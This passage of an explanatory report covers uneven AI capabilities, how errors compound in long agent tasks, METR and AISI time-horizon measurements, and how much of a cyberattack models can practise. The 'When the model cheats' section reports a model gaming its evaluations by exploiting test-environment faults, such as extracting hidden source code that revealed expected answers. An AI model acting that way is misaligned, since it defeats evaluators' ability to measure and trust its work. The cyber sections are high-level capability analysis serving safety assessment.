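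The raters used a separate scale for each ability, so a 5.59 in knowledge and a 1.99 in planning are not in the same unit. The gap between them also depends heavily on the statistical model, because nearly every question required both abilities. The systems correctly answered 59% of the questions involving factual knowledge and 57% of those involving planning. When tested on 20 simulated systems, the method recovered the shape of their profiles well, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the method. Comparing systems on one ability is safer, so Gemini's lead in planning is more convincing than the ranking of abilities. The researchers tested models on mostly text-based questions without scaffolds or external memory, so agents may have different profiles.

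### What an average conceals from a user

Users rarely have even a rough profile. They usually know a benchmark average or a tool's reputation, and Gans works out what that costs them. In this economic model, relying on the AI for a task is worth

$$U=1-\frac{\sigma^2}{q}$$

compared with not using it. Here $\sigma^2$ is the expected squared error on that task and $q$ is the largest error the user can tolerate before the tool does more harm than good. High stakes mean a low $q$.

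Let $\lambda$ be the number of points per unit of distance at which the AI has the right answer. A user who assumes tasks fall in gaps of average width between these points expects an average error of $1/(6\lambda)$. Because more tasks fall in wide gaps, the true average error is $1/(3\lambda)$, twice as much. With $\lambda=1$ and $q=0.25$, this user expects to gain 0.33 per task but loses 0.33 on average.

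Correcting the average doesn't solve the problem, because the error on the next task may be far above or below it. With $\lambda=1$ and $q=1/3$, using the AI for everything gains nothing on average. But by Gans's formula, a user who could see the error in advance and skip the bad tasks would gain about 0.34 per task, a third of the value of a perfect tool. When tasks differ in many ways, users are slow to learn from experience where the AI is reliable. Gans's model assumes the gaps exist, so it explains why unevenness reduces the AI's value to users but not how training produces it.

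### Whether the gaps will last

Google DeepMind researchers expect AI capabilities to remain uneven. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that training on verifiable rewards may even increase the unevenness by driving models towards specific goals. They acknowledge the opposing view that unevenness is a temporary phase of development, and that a sufficiently advanced system could train away its own weaknesses.

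Their worked example supports the opposing view. It converts each of a model's scores into the number of human standard deviations above or below the human average, then measures unevenness as the standard deviation of the converted scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above average in mathematics and 1.02 below in visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 above average in mathematics and 0.47 above in visual puzzles, which lowers the index to 0.91, but two tasks can't establish a trend. The index also caps scores (at three standard deviations in this example), so it will fall as weak skills catch up even if the strongest ones keep improving beyond the cap.

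If the gaps are lasting features of the training method, each generation of models should improve most on work that can be checked. Old failures would disappear, but similar ones would keep appearing wherever nobody had built a good reward. If the gaps close as training reaches them, a weak skill should improve soon after developers find a way to train models on it, and the remaining failures should increasingly involve tasks that people also find hard.

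The evidence suggests that individual gaps tend to close. Conversation improved in Yin and colleagues' experiment once training rewarded it, planning improved in the Gemini models, and METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose within a year. But progress has been uneven, and design work barely improved between OpenAI's last two major models. New training methods could close gaps sooner in work that is hard to check, and Mineault and colleagues accept that ordinary AI research may close the gaps before brain data can help. For now, the best predictor of how long a weakness will last is what it would cost a developer to build realistic practice for it.

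### Which parts of an attack a model can practise

The security researcher Sean Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, applied similar reasoning to hacking in January 2026. An attacker can exchange computing power for results when an agent can search for a solution without human help and a fast, accurate program can check it. It also helps if the agent can finish the search offline, before touching the target. The parts of an attack differ greatly in these respects:

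| Part of an attack | Signal of success | Room to fail and retry |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in a copy of the software | Quick, usually clear | Ample |
| Developing a way to exploit the flaw | Quick and clear | Ample |
| Choosing a worthwhile target | Slow, often unclear | Some |
| Entering a network and moving through it | Quick for each step, but none for whether anyone noticed | Little |
| Keeping access | Clear mainly when it fails | Little |
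| Deciding which data to take | Slow, needs judgment | Little |

Inside a real network, one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the whole operation, so an agent that learned by making 16 attempts and keeping the best cannot rely on repeated attempts there. Simulated networks allow some of this trial and error, because developers can reset them and automatically check whether the agent reached its goal. However, the agent will learn stealth only if the simulation includes defenders who react as real ones would.

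Heelan suggested watching whether companies automate the work of engineers who keep large computer systems running, because some errors in that job are also irreversible, such as deleting a live database. If companies began selling agents that could do all of that work with general-purpose models, the same models could probably handle much of an intruder's work inside a network. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

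## How small errors add up over a long task

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 32-step task only about one time in five if every step must succeed. This is one reason why models with expert skills failed for years at long jobs made of easy parts. For the same reason, small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in what an agent can finish.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

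Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent completes each one with probability $p$, and a single failure ruins the whole. If the steps are independent, the agent gets through the first two with probability $p\times p$, and through all of them with probability

$$P=p^n$$

The simulated attack in the AI Security Institute's April test took 32 steps, so that is a realistic length to try:

| Success on each step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Task length at which success falls to 50% |
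|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 72.5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 steps |

The last column comes from solving the formula for $n$, which shows that the longest task an agent can finish with probability $s$ has about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relation to argue that benchmarks of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it lets the agent finish tasks about ten times as long with the same probability of success.

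Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly. Claude Mythos Preview finished the April attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies a 96.3% success rate per step. At that rate it should have completed 18 steps on average, but it averaged 22. Its failures therefore came later than they would if the risk were the same at every step, perhaps because the later steps were harder or because the token budget was running out, but ten attempts are too few to tell.

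Steps are also easy to overcount, because an agent can put a hundred unrelated commands into one script and run them all at once. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) distinguished the amount of work in a task from its depth, the number of times the agent must read a result before it can choose its next commands. They estimated depth by telling models their turn limit and finding the smallest limit at which a model still succeeded. Of 296 automatically generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns.

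Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks, most of them divided into six segments, with later segments depending on earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller Chinese model, passed 74%. Over six segments, the gap widened to 47% against 16%. The researchers calculated the segment rates as an average that multiplies out to the final result, so the close match with $p^n$ is not independent support for the formula. The results do show how much a difference in reliability matters for current models, although the test did not include the strongest ones.

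### What recovery is worth

The formula so far assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it catches and repairs a share $r$ of its slips, the chance that a step goes wrong for good falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$, and the chance of finishing becomes

$$P=\left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

If an agent gets 95% of steps right ($p=0.95$) and repairs 80% of its errors ($r=0.8$), it leaves an unrepaired error on 1% of steps ($0.05\times0.2=0.01$). It then finishes a 32-step task 72.5% of the time. An agent that repaired nothing would have to make one-fifth as many errors, getting 99% of steps right, to match that rate.

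Early agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed attempts and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. The newer agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback, presumably because an agent can't correct a mistake it hasn't noticed.

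Some slips, such as setting off an alarm, can't be repaired. If one slip in ten is of this kind, an agent with $p=0.95$ that repairs everything else has a 0.5% chance of a fatal error at each step, so it finishes 32 steps 85% of the time.

### A half-life for AI agents

For most real tasks nobody can list the steps, let alone the chance of failing each one. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used human working time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines with task length the way a radioactive substance decays:

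$$S(t)=0.5^{t/h}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The half-life is the same thing as the 50% time horizon, and the model predicts every other horizon from it. Setting $S(t)$ equal to the required success rate $q$ and taking logarithms gives

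$$\frac{t}{h}=\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

For $q=0.8$ the result is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For $q=0.99$ it is 0.0145, or about one seventieth. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks that take about five hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks that take 14 minutes.

The first of these predictions is easy to test, because METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord was writing, these were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the ratio was consistently lower than predicted.

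Mineault and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. The ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as the half-life model predicts, but about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, and 0.04 for people. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio hardly changed. Models became less likely to fail at tasks of every length, but their success rate still declined with task length in the same pattern.

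A lower ratio means that success declines more gradually than the half-life model predicts. The agent does worse than predicted on tasks shorter than its half-life and better on longer ones. Hamilton (2026) captured this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which adds one parameter to the half-life model:

$$S(t)=0.5^{(t/h)^k}$$

This is Ord's constant-risk model when $k=1$, but when $k$ is below 1, the risk of failure appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of constant risk and conclude, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

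METR fits a third kind of curve, the log-logistic, whose 80% horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, as set out in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines. The three curves make quite different predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

| | Half-life | Log-logistic, $\beta=0.86$ | Weibull, $k=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
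| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 25% | 36% | 35% |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well and give nearly the same estimate for the 32-hour task. Their estimates differ much more at high reliability. In Ord's comparison, the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve was a twentieth of that from the log-logistic curve. A claim that an agent is 99% reliable on tasks of a certain length therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

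### Tasks that differ in kind

Ord's revised conclusion has a serious problem, which Ord had already noted in a footnote to the original paper. A success curve can flatten even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It fails 28% of one-hour tasks. As tasks get longer, nearly all the successes soon come from the easier kind, so going from nine-hour to ten-hour tasks reduces the success rate by only 7%. On the combined curve, the hourly risk of failure would appear to have fallen by three quarters, even though it was constant on each task.

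METR's data strongly suggest this kind of mixture. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only about one task in 64.

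Across models, repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) found that this happened in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one model at one task. If the outcome had depended only on the model and the length of the task, it would have happened in about 60%. Moss (*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, 2026) argues that ignoring differences between tasks other than length makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long.

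A 50% success rate can therefore reflect two kinds of failure. On the middle third of tasks, GPT-5 could do the work but sometimes slipped, as the $p^n$ formula assumes. On the tasks it never solved, something specific seems to have blocked it every time, and slightly better accuracy on the other steps would not have helped. Retrying helps an attacker only with the first kind of failure.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves alone cannot show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. When the 80% horizon on a log-logistic curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for most recent models, a mixture of constant-risk tasks could have produced the same curve. Repeated attempts give more information. If risk is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a similar task twice as long, so the horizon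 for two successes should be half the horizon for one. The gap should be more than twofold if risk falls as the agent works, and less than twofold if it rises.

Zhao found no model in METR's data whose gap was reliably more than twofold. Among the ten leading models in the newer release, the typical gap was about 1.4-fold. Taken at face value, this means that risk rises during a task, or that longer tasks are harder for AI in ways human working time doesn't reflect. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, all ten results were consistent with a constant risk. The method also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.

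The half-life formula describes the overall curve only roughly, but nobody has shown that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The large gap between people and models is uncertain for a similar reason. METR's human results combine people of different ability, which flattens the curve just as combining different tasks does.

### Whether one error leads to another

Independence can also fail within a single attempt, if a mistake makes the next one more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving a model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had all the knowledge it needed and no planning to do, so any failure had to come from not carrying out simple instructions.

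Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake, so the models were getting less accurate as they went along. Larger models completed more turns than smaller ones before making a mistake.

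The drop in accuracy had two likely causes. The growing record of the conversation might have been hard to handle whatever it contained, or the model's own errors in that record might have led to more. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

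Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they remained vulnerable to errors in it. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because checking used up space and introduced new errors. Deleting older turns helped, but that works only when the agent no longer needs them.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning ("thinking") before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held up even when every earlier answer was wrong. They had learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers over likely continuations. But their reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers, and the test removed their earlier reasoning from the record. They may have avoided the effect partly by ignoring their earlier work, which an agent inside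 a network often can't do.

Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single answer. Without it, no tested model could reliably add up more than six numbers. GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in every 9,750 additions. These models date from 2025. Adding numbers is also much simpler than running an intrusion, where each step offers many possible actions.

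The researchers read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning happens in more realistic work. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. These figures are rough because a loop of repeated mistakes can have other causes.

### Later tests of the same effect

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that thinking reduces the problem but does not always remove it. In the study, 11 reasoning models were given difficult problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and were told to check those solutions before writing their own. On 13 problems from the 2025 AIME competition, one wrong solution reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. On some other sets of problems, the accuracy of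 these two stronger models hardly changed.

Telling a model that the earlier solution was wrong did not restore its accuracy in most of the tests. In an arithmetic puzzle, its new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made from scratch were.

This result probably differs from Sinha and colleagues' because the tasks were different. In their experiment, a model could work out the new total without relying on its old answers. Cheng and colleagues' models saw a failed attempt at the same problem they still had to solve, which is closer to the situation of an agent that has just failed to get into a machine.

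Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested the small model Qwen3-8B on 400 easy bookkeeping steps, with thinking turned off. The model's errors in recognising records it had already seen rose about sixfold after step 200, but it never lost count of the records in 8,000 steps. When Serval secretly added 10 to the count, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. In another 20 runs, Serval put the correct count before every message, and the model returned to it within two steps each time. An accurate external record can therefore stop an error from spreading, at least for something as simple as a count.

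These experiments used small models or models from 2025, so they are only indirect evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests newer agents on long tasks that they carry out by typing commands. In the first 40 steps of long runs, 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Some repetition is sensible, such as rerunning a test after fixing a program, but the drop suggests that the newer model gets stuck less often. GPT-6 Astra also needed a median of 37 steps on one group of tasks, compared with 67 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. Even so, the leading models often made substantial progress on the benchmark's tasks without finishing them.

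## How the length of task an AI can finish is measured

METR's time horizons combine how long skilled people took to complete a set of tasks with how often an AI agent succeeded at the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. Models of that period had almost perfect scores on the shortest tasks but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. A time horizon puts both facts on one scale, in familiar units of time. The chart of these horizons became one of the best known in AI, and many people misread it.

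### From timed people to a fitted curve

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR describes the procedure as follows:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task against the clock. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people take one, two and four hours, the length is $\sqrt[3]{1\times2\times4}=2$ hours.
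2. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks. The agent then attempts each task in the main set six times, within limits on tokens and time.
3. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for cheating and check whether the agent had enough tokens.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

This is the log-logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian write as

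$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable agent, and $\beta$, measured here per doubling of task length, again sets how steeply success declines. The fitting software chooses the values that best match the recorded successes and failures. It gives less weight to tasks from large families, because near-copies of one task would otherwise dominate the result.

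Solving for the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability $q$ gives the horizon:

$$t_q=2^{\left(\alpha-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

For example, an agent with $\alpha=4.2$ and $\beta=0.6$ has a 50% horizon of $2^{4.2/0.6}=2^7$, or 128 minutes, because the log-odds are zero at 50% success. At 80% the odds are four to one and $\ln 4$ is 1.386, so the horizon is $2^{2.814/0.6}=2^{4.69}$, or 26 minutes. The agent's predicted success rate is 66% on one-hour tasks and 24% on eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-0.6}$, or 0.55.

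METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the estimate.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, not how long an agent can run. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error.

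An agent can also run for days without doing a long task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 workers could split them. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex system where each fix exposes another fault. By that definition, an intrusion is a long task because later steps depend on what the attacker has already found, while checking thousands of websites for the same weakness is many short tasks, even if it takes a month.

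The human times also need careful interpretation, because the people METR hires have never seen the project before. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so a task that counts as two hours in METR's suite might take an existing employee half an hour. This difference probably explains part of the gap that Naam found between benchmark horizons and horizons inside AI companies.

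METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with complete instructions and results that a program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR found similar exponential growth in horizons for several other subjects, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

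How long a task takes people strongly predicts AI success on METR's software tasks, but for some other kinds of work a horizon may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time hardly predicted success when METR tried the method on understanding video. A 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If an agent is as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a ten-hour one, the curve is almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50% is little guide to what the agent can do.

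### Running out of long tasks

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, and the best models' 50% horizon on it doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. In early 2026, METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

People had completed only five of those 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Across the whole suite, by contrast, 29% of the lengths are expert estimates, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The estimates are therefore concentrated among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest models.

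Changing the task suite changed the measured horizons of existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR says the horizons probably changed because the new tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Most of the new horizons still lay within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide.

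Models then improved faster than METR could add tasks. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* gave a horizon of just over two hours, which matches GPT-5's from August 2025. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours by the time the report appeared. It measured the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the task suite could barely distinguish between models at that level.

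In May, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks in its test suite took a person about 30 hours.

The formula shows why the estimates became so unstable. With the same slope as before ($\beta=0.6$), an agent that completes 60% of 16-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 26 hours, while one that completes 80% has a horizon of 79 hours. Twenty percentage points is about six tasks out of 31, so six results can triple the horizon, and the lengths of those tasks may be guesses. Once an agent completes nearly every task, the data no longer include the point where it starts to fail, so estimating the horizon requires extending the curve beyond the data.

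### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

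| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. There were few long tasks to begin with, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the results for several of them.

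METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, which makes 270 hours very hard to believe. The usual rule gives a figure that is at least plausible. It puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

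A model that cheats by exploiting a weakness in its test environment has shown some of the skill an attacker would want, and the usual rule counts the attempt as a failure. However, the model has not shown that it could do the days of engineering the task required. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced a different time horizon.

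### The longer tasks of November 2026

In November, Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and with the judgment tasks on which models did less well. The best model's 50% horizon was about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The November pace is fast, but it falls between the doubling times already measured on the 228-task suite, which were about 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review gave the original chart's doubling time as four months, which is close to the more recent trend but much faster than the trend since 2019.

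Longer tasks are needed to find the limits of the best models, but it is harder to establish how long they take humans. Paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, and estimates can easily be wrong by a large factor. Nguyen and Fithian, writing a month before the update, warned that the old relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold beyond 30 hours. Horizons could rise quickly without much improvement in the models if week-long tasks turn out to be little harder for AI than day-long ones, or rise slowly despite large improvements if they turn out to be much harder.

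### Why the trend is firmer than the hours

The doubling time has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons moved much more. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, even though a person who gives up after hours of work has shown that the task can take at least that long. Accounting for these attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. People also work at very different speeds. If all of METR's times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

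The arithmetic of growth explains most of the difference. Suppose that every human time is too long by a factor $c$. Each horizon is then too long by the same factor, and when we compare two models the error cancels:

$$\log_2\frac{c\,h_2}{c\,h_1}=\log_2\frac{h_2}{h_1}$$

The number of doublings between the models is unchanged, so the doubling time is too.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people change the measured doubling time if they are larger for long tasks than for short ones. For example, if the best horizon rises from 10 minutes to 10 hours in two years, the doubling time is 4.1 months. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR thought, the horizon has risen only to five hours, and the doubling time is 4.9 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner than a typical expert. If so,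 long tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart suggests. Overestimated times for the long tasks would have the opposite effect, and nobody outside METR has the data to determine which effect is larger.

Nguyen and Fithian reached a similar view with a different method. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, which they fitted to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting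 better than METR's did.

They then calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into hours. Once rescaled, these scores were almost identical to the points on METR's chart. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of how much better each model is than the last, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

It is less clear whether progress has sped up outside these kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that can't be checked automatically.

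### The cyber version

The AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea to hacking. The tasks in its "narrow" cyber suite ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, using skills such as working out what a program does without its source code. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts completed over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest are expert estimates.

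AISI reports the horizon at 80% success rather than 50%, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. METR measured a horizon of about two hours for the same model on its first suite, but at 50% success. METR's 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so its equivalent figure would be roughly 20 to 30 minutes. Most of the difference between the two results therefore comes from the different success rates.

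In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Both estimates depend on a small number of models, but no single model accounts for the faster one. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated an 80% doubling time from METR's software results for the same period and got 4.2 months. The main estimates compare as follows:

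| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% success, 2019–2025 | 6.4 months | 3.6-fold |
| METR, 50% success, since 2023 (228 tasks) | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| METR, 50% success, since 2024 (228 tasks) | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| METR, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| AISI, 80% success, estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, 80% success, estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

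All of these growth rates are fast, but their results soon diverge. After two years, a doubling time of 4.3 months gives a 48-fold increase, while one of 2.9 months gives a 300-fold increase. The estimates describe past growth much better than they predict when a model will reach any particular level.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted, and AISI's suite, like METR's, became too easy to measure how long a task the newest models could finish. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and people had completed few of these under timed conditions. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. With so few failures, AISI could not tell how quickly either model's success would decline on longer tasks, or whether the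 two models marked the start of a faster trend.

The 2.5-million-token limit keeps results comparable over time, but it also lowers the scores. AISI allows 40 times as many tokens when it tests models on complete simulated attacks, and a well-funded attacker would have no reason to stop at 2.5 million. Newer models benefit most from a larger token budget, so the limit may also hide some of the growth in time horizons. Without the limit, however, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

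The content of the tasks biases the measure in the other direction, because they test isolated skills, as hacking puzzles do. AISI had only two simulated networks at the time, too few to calculate a time horizon for whole intrusions.

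## Single hacking skills: solving puzzles and finding software flaws

AISI's cyber horizons come from tests that isolate one skill at a time, and such tests are almost too easy for the best models. In late 2023, the best models failed more than nine in ten attempts at beginner exercises. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got full marks on a benchmark that requires working attacks on part of a web browser. A model can score this well and still be unable to break into an organisation, because the test designers have already done some of the attacker's work.

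### What the tests isolate

Besides capture-the-flag puzzles, two kinds of test are commonly used to measure single hacking skills. In flaw-finding tests, the model is given a program and must find where an attacker could make it misbehave. In exploit tests, the model is given a known flaw and must write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow, such as running the attacker's commands.

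Designers keep these tests manageable by choosing the target, setting up the tools and supplying the relevant files, which leaves the model fewer decisions to make. A puzzle is also guaranteed to have a solution, whereas an intruder can't be sure that a real machine has a way in. Failed attempts use only computing time, and nobody is watching for them. The task usually ends once the model finds the hidden text or gains control, so it doesn't have to decide what to do next.

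### From beginners' exercises to expert ones

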